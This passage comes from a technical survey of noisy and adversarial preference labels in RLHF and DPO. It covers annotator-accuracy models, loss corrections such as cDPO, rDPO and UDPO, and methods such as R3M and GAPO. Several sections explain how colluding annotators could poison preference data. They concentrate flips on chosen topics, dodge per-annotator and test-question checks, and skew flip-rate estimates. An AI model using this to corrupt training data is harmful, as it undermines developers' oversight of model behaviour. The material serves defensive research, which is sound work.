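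The method works because annotators' accuracy affects how often they agree. If annotator i has accuracy a_i and s_i = 2a_i − 1, then under the model annotators i and j agree with probability (1 + s_i s_j)/2. Three annotators with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% therefore agree pairwise on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the products s₁s₂ = 0.48, s₁s₃ = 0.32 and s₂s₃ = 0.24. Then s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so s₁ is 0.8 or −0.8, and the first annotator is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

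Agreement rates alone would look the same if every annotator's accuracy were reversed, so the learner has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong on average. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) make this assumption for each of three groups of annotators and use the groups to find a good starting point. A poor starting point can leave the calculation stuck on a wrong answer, but they prove that one round of updates from a good one is enough to come close to the best possible accuracy. The majority of annotators need not be competent. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which most of the crowd are spammers and the method still finds the right labels, while majority voting fails.

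Preference data fit the model badly. On pairs with a reward gap of 1, an honest annotator appears to be 73% accurate, because the model treats Bradley-Terry randomness as annotator error. If some pairs are harder than others, honest errors cluster on them and are no longer independent. In the most troubling case, the model may put the accuracy of someone with a consistent minority taste below 50% and count their votes in favour of the responses they rejected.

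Adversaries can also collude, which breaks the independence assumption. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for collusion in the table of agreement rates between annotators. When honest annotators err independently, their agreement rates can all be calculated from a few numbers per person, and coordinated answers do not fit that pattern. The method uses this difference to separate adversaries from honest annotators. For two-label questions it requires more than four honest annotators, and it assumes that the adversaries cannot see the honest answers.

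Colluders can respond by imitating honest voters, each deviating independently from a shared set of false answers. To tell which group is honest, Traganitis and Giannakis therefore need either one trusted annotator or the assumption that most annotators are honest.

### Questions with known answers

A few trusted labels can supply this information. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proves that a developer can find the best items in a collection even if most raters are unreliable and some collude. The number of items the developer must rate personally depends on the share of reliable raters and the accuracy required, not on the size of the collection. The reliable raters must roughly agree with the developer's ordering of the items, so the result is more useful for judging factual quality than for learning what a varied public wants.

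Developers can also measure carelessness directly by mixing questions with obvious answers into the annotators' work and seeing who gets them wrong. An annotator whose true error rate is 10% will usually get about 7 to 13 of 100 such questions wrong.

An adversary who recognises the test questions can answer them correctly. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) models "crafty" adversaries who give wrong answers only on harder tasks. The equivalent in preference data is to falsify close comparisons. These take the fewest flips to reverse, and they are hard to check with test questions because honest people disagree about them.

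*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) reviews extensions of Horowitz and Manski's intervals to data that an analyst has partly verified. If the analyst picks labels at random and confirms that they are genuine, those labels alone give an unbiased estimate of the clean share. But a preference often has no correct answer to check against, so the analyst has to examine the annotator rather than the text to establish that an honest person gave the label.

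### Flips on chosen pairs

A targeted attack concentrates its label flips on a few influential pairs, so a cluster of unexpected labels there is a warning sign, provided the developer checks those pairs.

In the earlier ten-topic dataset, suppose ten annotators each label ten pairs per topic, and four of them collude against one topic. The four supply 40 of that topic's 100 labels, and about 29 of those 40 would favour the careful answer if labelled honestly. They flip 24 of the 29, which is enough to reverse the majority preference on the topic. Each colluder has changed only 6 of their 100 labels across all topics. The share of each colluder's labels that favours the careful answer falls from 73% to 67%, but chance alone moves this share by about 4 points, so a check of each annotator's overall record would probably miss the collusion.

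A comparison within the topic would not, because there the colluders favour the careful answer in 5 of 40 cases and the honest annotators do so in 44 of 60. The colluders could avoid this contrast by spreading their 24 flips evenly over all ten topics, but then they would not reverse any topic. An adversary whose flips match random noise in every respect can do only as much harm as random noise.

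Real data are not sorted by the topics an attacker targets, so a developer may not know which comparison to make. If the developer finds the contrast, it shows only that two groups disagree about one topic. Four honest people with a different view on it could have produced the same labels.

### Estimating the flip rate

Several corrected losses need the flip rate η as an input. A developer can estimate it from repeated questions, annotator models or test questions, and also from pairs on which one response is far better. At a reward gap of 5, clean labels favour the better response 99.3% of the time. Random flips at η = 0.1 reduce this to 89.5%, and no larger gap can raise it above 90%. The error rate on such pairs therefore approximates η, if η is the same for easy and hard pairs.

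An adversary can keep this estimate low by leaving the easy pairs alone, so that the data look clean, or make it too high by falsifying them. An overestimate worsens the amplification that Yang and colleagues observed with a corrected loss.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate flip rate for each pair, using logistic regression on the lengths of the two responses, their probability under the language model, and the rewards that the model currently implies. Training alternates between updating the flip estimates and the language model. The method can capture annotators who make more mistakes on long or difficult texts. But the data do not determine both the reward gap and the flip rate of each pair, so the result depends on flips actually following the chosen features. The paper treats distraction and malicious alteration as a single process, but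 an attacker who selects pairs for their effect on a target has no reason to choose them by length or difficulty, and the model's rewards may already reflect the attack.

### Does filtering disagreement remove minority views?

If sincere disagreement and coordinated falsification can produce identical labels, a filter that removes one will also remove the other. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with how toxic they find texts, including those in African American English. They also cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. A filter that favours the larger group could discard the labels of the people who understand the language best.

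Majority voting has a similar effect without removing anyone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels, and the models predicted preferences about as decisively when annotators disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. Training on every individual label did not solve this problem. A reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each response was better at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed about.

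An alternative is to remove annotators who are inconsistent with themselves instead of those who disagree with others, which keeps consistent minorities. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, on a 100-point scale, so this filter also shifts the result towards higher harm ratings. Demographic traits and political views explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that the filter does not single out a particular social group. The filter would still keep every consistent adversary, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it improves the reward model.

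Another approach preserves annotator disagreement in the training target. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the fraction of annotators who prefer each response instead of a single winning label. This preserves minority views and limits how far an adversary can shift the target for a single pair. An adversary who controls a tenth of a pair's labels can move the fraction by at most ten percentage points, but could reverse the majority label if annotators are closely divided. The approach needs at least two labels per pair, and many datasets have only one.

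Whether dissent should count also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the developer's own judgement, those who provide evidence about the right answer, and those who have authority to decide how the model should behave. OpenAI selected annotators partly for agreement in its 2022 work on RLHF, which makes sense if their task is to apply the developer's standards. Anthropic's researchers did not filter for agreement in their 2022 work, and mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. If annotators have authority to decide, an unusual label is no reason to exclude the person who gave it. The developer then has to verify that each account belongs to a real and eligible person, which statistical tests on the labels cannot do.

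## Loss corrections for random label flips

A developer who has an estimate of the flip rate η can build it into the training loss without changing the dataset. Let z be the margin of a pair, which is the model's current reward for the response labelled as preferred minus its reward for the other response. In DPO, the reward is the implicit one, β log(π_θ/π_ref). The ordinary loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and reversing the label changes z to −z. Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the corrected losses have short formulas.

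### The smoothed loss

If labels flip at rate η, the probability of the observed label is (1 − η)σ(z) + ησ(−z). The exact negative log-likelihood is therefore

−log[(1 − η)σ(z) + ησ(−z)].

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, takes the average outside the logarithm:

(1 − η)ℓ(z) + ηℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + ηz.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive the cDPO loss with Jensen's inequality. The negative logarithm of an average is at most the average of the negative logarithms, so the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. Label smoothing, a standard classification technique that trains towards 1 − η instead of 1, leads to the same formula. As the right-hand side shows, the cDPO loss adds a penalty of η for every unit of margin.

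Suppose the true reward gap is 1, so that 73.1% of clean labels favour the better response, and η = 0.2. Flipping lowers the share to 63.9%, and ordinary training would learn a gap of 0.57. Smoothing applies the flipping formula a second time when it should undo it, so the smoothed loss is lowest at a predicted preference of η + (1 − 2η) × 63.9% = 58.3%, which is a gap of only 0.34.

### The unbiased loss

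Ray Chowdhury and colleagues look for a loss u whose average over random flips equals the clean loss at every margin. This gives two equations, the second being the first with z replaced by −z:

(1 − η)u(z) + ηu(−z) = ℓ(z)

(1 − η)u(−z) + ηu(z) = ℓ(−z).

Multiplying the first by 1 − η and the second by η, then subtracting, removes u(−z). The factor left in front of u(z) is (1 − η)² − η² = 1 − 2η, so

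u(z) = [(1 − η)ℓ(z) − ηℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2η) = ℓ(z) − ηz/(1 − 2η).

This is the loss of robust DPO (rDPO). At η = 0.2 and a margin of 1 in favor of the correct label, the clean loss is 0.313, and only the rDPO loss equals this value when averaged over the random flips.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average over flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| Smoothed (cDPO) | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
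| Exact likelihood | 0.448 | 1.018 | 0.562 |
| Unbiased (rDPO) | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

Zhou and colleagues write the same correction as a change to the label. They replace y with (y − η)/(1 − 2η), so at η = 0.2 a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33. A clean label of 1 is recorded correctly 80% of the time, so its corrected value averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The derivation of u does not depend on the logistic loss, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also apply it to reward models and to other loss functions.

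The correction also makes the loss more variable. At a margin of 1, the flips give the rDPO loss on a single label a standard deviation of 0.67 when η = 0.2 and 2.45 when η = 0.4. Offsetting the flips takes about 2.8 times as many labels at η = 0.2 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4.

### How hard each label pushes

Under the ordinary loss, a label pushes the margin up with strength σ(−z). Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO subtracts η from this strength and that rDPO adds η/(1 − 2η). The table uses η = 0.2.

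| Margin | Predicted preference for the labelled response | Ordinary | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

With cDPO, the push stops when the predicted preference reaches 1 − η, here 80%, and reverses beyond that. With rDPO, the push never falls below a third. Each label moves the policy faster under rDPO than under ordinary DPO, in the right direction if the label is correct and in the wrong direction if it is flipped. Because most labels are correct, the policy moves in the right direction on average.

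Part of that speed comes from the size of the gradients. DPO usually starts from the reference policy, where every margin is zero, so at the first step the gradients of the three DPO losses differ only in length. At η = 0.4 they are scaled by 0.5 for the ordinary loss, 0.1 for cDPO and 2.5 for rDPO. For plain gradient descent, this difference is equivalent to a change of learning rate.

### Flexible models and finite data

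The rDPO loss is unbounded below. As z grows, ℓ(z) approaches zero while −ηz/(1 − 2η) keeps falling. Averaged over all possible flips, the flipped labels offset this decrease, but a finite dataset may not contain enough of them.

Suppose ten people label the same pair and nine choose response A. At a flip rate of η = 0.2, the corrected share for A is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6, or 117%. No reward gap can produce a preference above 100%, so the corrected loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If the true gap is 1, at least nine of ten noisy labels favour the better response on about 7.5% of pairs.

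Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the corrected share is always 133% or −33%. A network flexible enough to fit each pair separately can drive the loss towards minus infinity by becoming ever more confident in every label, including the flipped ones. Ordinary DPO can also memorise labels, but its gradient shrinks as it does so. cDPO limits the gap from a memorised wrong label to 1.39 in the wrong direction, which is the best argument for smoothing.

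The rDPO loss is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss only for a policy chosen without looking at the labels. Training chooses a policy that scores well on these particular labels, so that policy's rDPO loss can be far below its clean loss. Limiting the size of the parameters keeps the rDPO loss from falling without bound, and the proofs assume such limits. In practice, developers can stop training early.

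### The guarantee and its history

The abstract of the 2024 paper by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues gives a suboptimality gap of order

√(d/n) / (1 − 2η)

for log-linear policies with d features and n pairs. It assumes good coverage by the reference policy, meaning that the features of that policy's responses vary in every direction. The bound in the body of the paper, which also shows the dependence on β and the curvature factor 1/γ, has a second term:

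√κ/(γβ(1 − 2η)) · √(d/n) + √κ · (d/n)^(1/4).

Here κ compares how much the features vary under any policy in the class with how much they vary under the reference policy. For large n the second term dominates, and halving it takes 16 times as many labels rather than four times as many. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues drop this term when the covariance matrix of the sampled feature differences is invertible, which means the collected pairs cover every direction. The rate in the abstract requires this stronger condition.

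Zhou and colleagues read the general-case rate in the 2024 proof as n^(−1/4), and in 2025 they proved a rate of n^(−1/2) for the same estimator. The improvement comes from a smaller λ, a constant that both proofs add to the covariance matrix to handle directions with little data. This constant contributes an error proportional to √λ. The 2024 proof requires λ of order √(d/n), which makes the error of order (d/n)^(1/4). The 2025 proof requires λ only of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

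The newer result does not require the sample matrix to be invertible, but it still needs coverage of the whole policy class. Pairs drawn from the reference model must vary in every direction in which pairs from any candidate policy would vary, including undesirable ones. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that standard DPO needs a condition of this kind. They also note that the factor 1/(1 − 2η) matches a known lower bound, so a better loss could not remove it.

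These rates apply to log-linear policies. The 2024 theorem on parameter error also covers smooth neural networks, but its bound for them includes a term that stays constant as the number of labels grows.

### The 2024 experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on IMDb film reviews. They trained GPT-2 large, a small language model, to write positive continuations of reviews from their first 20 tokens, and used a sentiment classifier to supply the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and flipped each training label with probability 0.4. The table gives the mean reward of the trained policies.

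| Training route | Clean labels, ordinary loss | Noisy labels, ordinary loss | Noisy labels, smoothed loss | Noisy labels, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The design suited the method. The flips were random, the flip rate was known, and the better review was always labelled as preferred before flipping, so the original labels had no Bradley-Terry randomness. The DPO runs took 1,000 steps of 16 pairs on 10,000 training pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data, so the model had little time to memorise labels.

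The second test used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, whose flip rate is unknown. It measured how often a judge model rated the policy's answer above the dataset's chosen one. With Llama-2-7b, this win rate improved on the initial model's by 51.2% under rDPO, 45.8% under DPO and 39.2% under cDPO. With GPT-2 large, the improvements were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The researchers tried four values of η for rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best on part of the test set, and used the same value for cDPO. Because they tuned η only for rDPO, this result is weaker evidence than the IMDb one.

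Outperforming DPO also does not prove that the correction removed noise. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 1,697 synthetic pairs of cautious and risky financial answers. When they flipped about 27% of the labels and used rDPO, the policy did better than one trained with DPO on the original labels. The theory does not predict this, since flips can only destroy information. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the noise acts like label smoothing and reduces overoptimisation.

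### The exact likelihood as a training loss

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from what ordinary training does with noisy labels. Given enough data, it learns a distorted gap z′ that satisfies

σ(z′) = η + (1 − 2η)σ(z),

where z is the true gap. Solving for z′ and putting the result into the ordinary loss gives, apart from a constant,

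−log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η).

Training with this loss makes z itself the undistorted gap. The paper calls the loss unbiased reward model (URM) loss when training a reward model and UDPO when training a policy.

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − η gives (1 − η)σ(z) + ησ(−z), so the new loss is the exact likelihood from which cDPO and rDPO began. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes cDPO as an upper bound on this likelihood and rDPO as an unbiased correction of it. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had set the exact likelihood aside because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. That difference concerns the loss's value, but given enough labels and the right η, its minimum still lies at the true gap, as it does for rDPO.

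The two losses behave differently during training. The exact likelihood loss stays between −log(1 − η) and −log η, which are 0.22 and 1.61 for η = 0.2. Its gradient is largest at a margin of ½ log(η/(1 − η)), which is −0.69 for the same η, and a label that strongly contradicts the model contributes almost no gradient. This protects a model that is mostly right from flipped labels. But because the loss is not convex, correct labels will have little effect on a model that has gone wrong early.

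Wang and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's helpful dialogues and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-5 compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before preference training. The table shows win rates in per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, using the best setting for each method at each flip rate.

| Loss | Dialogue, 0% | Dialogue, 20% | Dialogue, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
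|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Under label flips, rDPO and UDPO perform far better than DPO, while smoothing barely helps. UDPO's lead over rDPO is small here, given that each figure has a sampling error of about one point with 1,000 test prompts. The lead is larger for Qwen-3-1.7B, where UDPO averages 79.4% over the six conditions and rDPO averages 74.5%. Three human judges compared answers to 100 prompts for the Qwen model at 40% flips and gave UDPO 67.6% and DPO 62.6%, a smaller difference than the nine points with GPT-5 as the judge.

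The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 20 answers. On Llama-3.2-3B, the URM loss averaged 79.4%, while the ordinary, smoothed and rDPO-style losses were all within 0.2 points of 75.6%. The benefit also held in full reinforcement learning. With Qwen-3-1.7B on dialogues with 40% of labels flipped, policies trained against a URM reward model won 56.5% of comparisons, compared with 48.5% for those trained against an ordinary one.

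The TL;DR results without added flips show a 14-point lead over DPO, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise already in the data. But IPO, an older method that uses a squared loss instead of a logistic one and has no flip-rate parameter, reached 86.5% in the same test. Much of the lead may therefore come from preventing overconfidence, regardless of how noisy the labels are.

The settings also indicate that a serves here more as a tuning parameter than as an estimate of η. The researchers searched over a = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to flip rates of 29%, 38% and 44%. They recommend 0.8, together with a rescaling that restores the size of the gradients, but few datasets can have 44% of their labels flipped at random.

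### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The methods for estimating η have wide margins of error. The table shows the gap a model learns with each loss, given unlimited labels, when the true gap is 1 and the true flip rate is 0.2.

| Assumed η | Gap learned with cDPO | Gap learned with rDPO or the exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 1.71 |
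| 0.4 | 0.11 | Infinite |

Assuming too low a flip rate corrects only part of the distortion, while assuming too high a rate exaggerates the gap between the responses. The estimate becomes infinite once the assumed rate reaches 36.1%, the share of labels that favour the worse response. On a single pair, no assumed rate below one half can reverse the order of the responses, so a wrong rate has little effect on a policy with a light KL penalty, which depends mostly on that order. When pairs share features, however, an exaggerated gap on one pair can distort the estimates for others.

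Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating η does not harm their loss, and they advise setting it high. Their proof assumes that the better response wins every clean comparison, which makes the ideal gap infinite. The result fails when clean preferences are random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, as the last two rows show. Under the proof's assumption, rDPO with too high a rate also drives the gap to infinity, but its loss is then unbounded below even with unlimited data.

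A flip rate that is right on average can still be wrong for each pair, and Xu and colleagues criticise cDPO for using one setting for all pairs. Suppose annotators reverse 30% of the labels on two difficult topics and 5% on eight others, with a true gap of 1 everywhere. Correcting with the average rate of 10% gives estimated gaps of 0.47 on the difficult topics and 1.15 on the rest. A single setting still helped when Wang and colleagues tested a milder version, in which flips were more likely when two answers had similar scores. At an average flip rate of 20%, Qwen-3-1.7B had a win rate of 77.9% with UDPO, 73.3% with rDPO and 68.7% with DPO.

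### Flips that do not average out

The rDPO correction works by making two errors cancel. At a flip rate of η = 0.2, a label whose true value is 1 counts as 1.33 if it is intact, which is a third too much, and as −0.33 if it is flipped, which is four thirds too little. With four intact labels for every flipped one, these errors cancel, but only if the flipped and intact labels concern the same feature differences.

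An attacker can break that balance without changing the overall flip rate. In the ten-topic dataset, 24 chosen flips in each of four topics turned splits of 73 to 27 into 49 to 51. Correcting with η = 0.1, which is close to the true share of wrong labels, gives 48.75 to 51.25 on those topics, so all four preferences stay reversed. On the six untouched topics, the correction raises the gap from an accurate 0.99 to 1.31.

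More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the flips are not independent draws whose errors cancel. Yang and colleagues describe the fixed shift that a flip makes to the DPO gradient. An attacker can pick flips whose shifts add up in one direction, and rDPO then amplifies the sum. For the same reason, the bound of Zhou and colleagues for rDPO under an adversary keeps a term in α that more labels cannot remove. Using the exact likelihood would not correct the result for the four topics either, because with separate topics and these splits, its minimum is at the same gaps as that of rDPO.

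## Bounded losses, outlier terms and sample selection

The corrected losses apply one flip rate to every pair. Other methods cap a suspicious-looking pair's influence, attribute its label to error, reduce its weight or drop it, and most need no estimate of the flip rate. Many judge a pair by its loss, which is high when the label contradicts the current model. Loss is a weak signal of corruption because Bradley-Terry randomness also produces high-loss labels, and an attacker who reverses the majority on a topic makes the honest labels there look like outliers.

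### Outlier terms in R3M

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* introduces R3M, which gives every pair its own outlier term δ_i. With z_i for the margin, each pair contributes

−log σ(z_i + δ_i) + λ|δ_i|

to the loss. A positive δ_i makes a surprising label probable without any change to the rewards, and the penalty λ sets the price of doing so. Statisticians call this an ℓ1 penalty and use it because it sets many terms to exactly zero. Training alternates between two steps. For the current model, the best outlier term is

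δ_i = max{log(1/λ − 1) − z_i, 0}.

An ordinary gradient step then updates the model, with the outlier terms held fixed. The method works for reward models and DPO and adds negligible computation.

Substituting the formula into the gradient shows that the outlier term caps each label's influence at λ. If the margin is above log(1/λ − 1), the term is zero and the label pushes with its usual strength σ(−z_i), which is then at most λ. Below that threshold, z_i + δ_i equals the threshold and the label pushes with strength exactly λ. The strength is therefore min{σ(−z_i), λ} for every label. With λ = 0.2, a reversed label at a margin of −3 pushes with a strength of 0.2 instead of 0.95, so it cancels about four correct labels at a margin of 3 instead of twenty.

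The cap also limits the influence of correct labels. At a margin of zero, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5, so if λ is below 0.5, every pair counts as an outlier when DPO training starts. If λ is above 0.5, outliers are rare, but the cap removes less than half of any label's gradient.

A tight cap also exaggerates preferences. Suppose many people label one pair, 73% of them favour response A, and λ = 0.2. The fit settles where 73σ(−z) = 27 × 0.2, which gives a reward gap of 2.53, compared with 0.99 without the cap. A split of 51 to 49 gives a gap of 1.44 instead of 0.04. If an attacker has narrowly reversed the majority on a topic, R3M with this setting learns a clear preference for the wrong response.

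The paper's theorem bounds the mean squared error of the reward gaps by

(4/γ²) · (4s/n + C₀d/n),

where s is the number of wrong labels, d the number of prompt-response combinations and C₀ a constant. The curvature factor here also depends on the largest outlier term. The proof sets the penalty to 1/n in an objective that averages the likelihood over the n pairs but sums the penalties. This corresponds to λ = 1 in the update above, at which the cap never applies and every outlier term is zero. The theorem therefore describes ordinary maximum likelihood (with bounded rewards), and it gives no reason to prefer R3M.

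The case for R3M has to come from experiments. The researchers trained simulated robots on preference labels that they computed from the true reward and then corrupted in three ways. R3M had a higher average return than the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 settings, although the ranges over ten runs often overlapped. The hardest corruption reversed the labels on the clearest pairs in each batch. The table shows each return as a share of the return from training on the true reward, with the ordinary loss first and R3M second.

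| Task | 6.25% of labels reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M helps slightly in most of these cases, but neither loss survives the reversal of the clearest quarter.

In the language model experiments, the researchers trained Llama-2 7B with DPO on existing human labels. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared its answers with those of the model before preference training. R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. Outlier terms were positive for 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Claude agreed with the labels of these pairs less often than with the others, so a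 positive term is some evidence that a label is wrong. However, the number of positive terms depends on λ and is not an error rate.

### A flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues keep the exact likelihood loss but replace the common flip rate η with an estimate η(x) for each pair:

−log[(1 − η(x))σ(z) + η(x)σ(−z)].

Each label then pushes the margin with strength

σ(−z) · (1 − 2η(x))σ(z) / [(1 − 2η(x))σ(z) + η(x)].

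The push is zero at η(x) = 0.5 and changes sign above it. With η(x) = 0.8 and a margin of 1, its strength is −0.33, so training moves the model towards the response that the label rejected. The losses with a single flip rate below one half cannot correct a label in this way. However, a wrong estimate of η(x) can also reverse a correct label.

Xu and colleagues prove two results about the method. If the flip rates are known, the corrected loss has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean data. If the model already predicts clean preferences exactly, gradient descent converges quickly to the right flip parameters. The algorithm, however, has to learn the preferences and the flip parameters at the same time, and each result assumes that one of them is already correct. In practice, performance depends heavily on the starting point. With 20% of labels flipped in a dialogue dataset, the trained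 model ranked 98.6% of clean test pairs correctly when the researchers fitted the flip estimates first, and 85.0% when they skipped this warm-up.

The main experiment trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that each policy's implicit reward ranked correctly.

| Loss | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
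|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' loss | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

Accuracy falls surprisingly little between 10% and 40% flips because of the experiment's design. The researchers generated the flips with a logistic model of features such as response length, and reversed every label whose flip probability exceeded 0.8. Their method fits the same kind of model, using only the length features. Once it has learned where the reversals are, a reversed label is as informative as a clean one. The experiment therefore shows how well the method can work when errors follow a simple, observable rule.

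Answer quality also improved less than ranking did. At 40% flips, a judge model preferred the policy's answers to the initial model's 69.8% of the time with the new loss and 64.4% with DPO. DPO scored lower at 20% flips, at 56.4%, so this measure does not track label noise closely. The new loss had a larger lead on Llama-3.1-8B, with 68.5% against 56.1%.

### Bounded losses and distributionally robust DPO

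A loss with an upper limit also restrains wrong labels. One candidate is σ(−z), the probability that the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded label, which always lies between 0 and 1. (A squared loss on the predicted probability is bounded as well.) Random flips change its average to

(1 − η)σ(−z) + ησ(z) = η + (1 − 2η)σ(−z).

The flips shift and rescale the loss but do not move its minimum, so the developer does not need to know η as long as it is below one half. However, such a loss can recover only the order of two responses, not how much better one of them is. With labels split 73 to 27, for example, the average loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so even clean data lead to an infinite gap.

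DR-DPO, a method from 2024, contains this loss as a special case. Yang and colleagues write its objective as

−b · log(average of exp(−ℓ_i/b)),

where ℓ_i is the DPO loss of pair i and b is a constant. At b = 1, which they used, exp(−ℓ_i) equals σ(z_i), so minimising the objective is the same as minimising the average of σ(−z_i). A correct label at a margin of 3 has about twenty times the weight of a reversed label on the same pair.

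The name stands for "distributionally robust", which normally means the opposite treatment. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions within some distance of the observed one. It suits cases in which the model's users differ from the people who labelled the data. The worst distribution contains more of the pairs that the model handles badly, so the method gives more weight to pairs with a high loss. KLDPO does this using KL divergence as the distance. In Yang and colleagues' version, a pair's weight grows exponentially with its loss, up to a limit of 10. If the model is mostly right, the pairs that reach the limit are those with reversed labels. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance instead, and in practice adds a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to the features.

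Yang and colleagues included these methods in their Reddit experiment with 30% of the labels flipped. The table again shows the KL divergence from the clean DPO policy.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Longest feature differences | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DR-DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
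| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

DR-DPO amplified both attacks. It gives more weight to labels that fit the current model, and once an attack has shifted the model, the false labels are the ones that fit. Its result without flipped labels is surprising, because the calculation above predicts exaggerated gaps on clean data.

KLDPO and WDPO are almost as far from the clean policy without an attack as with one. A policy that ignored the labels would look just as stable. Both methods guard against a change in the mix of prompts or annotators, but flips chosen by an attacker change the labels on the same prompts, which neither method can detect.

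### Weights from a stress test

Instead of looking at the loss, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, test how easily a small change to the model undoes a learned preference. Their method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. The margin M_i is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For each batch of pairs, GAPO does the following:

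1. Compute g, the gradient of the batch's average margin.
2. Move a copy of the model a small distance ρ in the direction −g, which lowers the average margin fastest. This copy is the anchor.
3. For each pair, compute the anchor gap Γ_i, which is the margin under the current model minus the margin under the anchor.
4. Update the current model along the gradient of each M_i, with weight βσ(m − βΓ_i), where β and m are constants.

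A pair whose margin drops sharply at the anchor thus gets a small weight. To first order, Γ_i is ρ times the length of the pair's gradient times the cosine of the angle between that gradient and g.

This formula gives little reason to expect that GAPO protects against flipped labels. If the margin were linear in the parameters, reversing a label would reverse the pair's gradient and the sign of Γ_i. Under random flips, correctly labelled pairs would then have positive gaps on average and flipped pairs negative ones, so GAPO would give the flipped pairs more weight. Any benefit must come from how neural networks change during training, and Cho and colleagues claim no robustness guarantee.

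The measured benefit was a modest separation between flipped and clean pairs. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the flipped pairs' average weight was 16.9% below that of the clean pairs by the end of the first pass through the data. Flipped labels made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest, so about 70% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were still correct.

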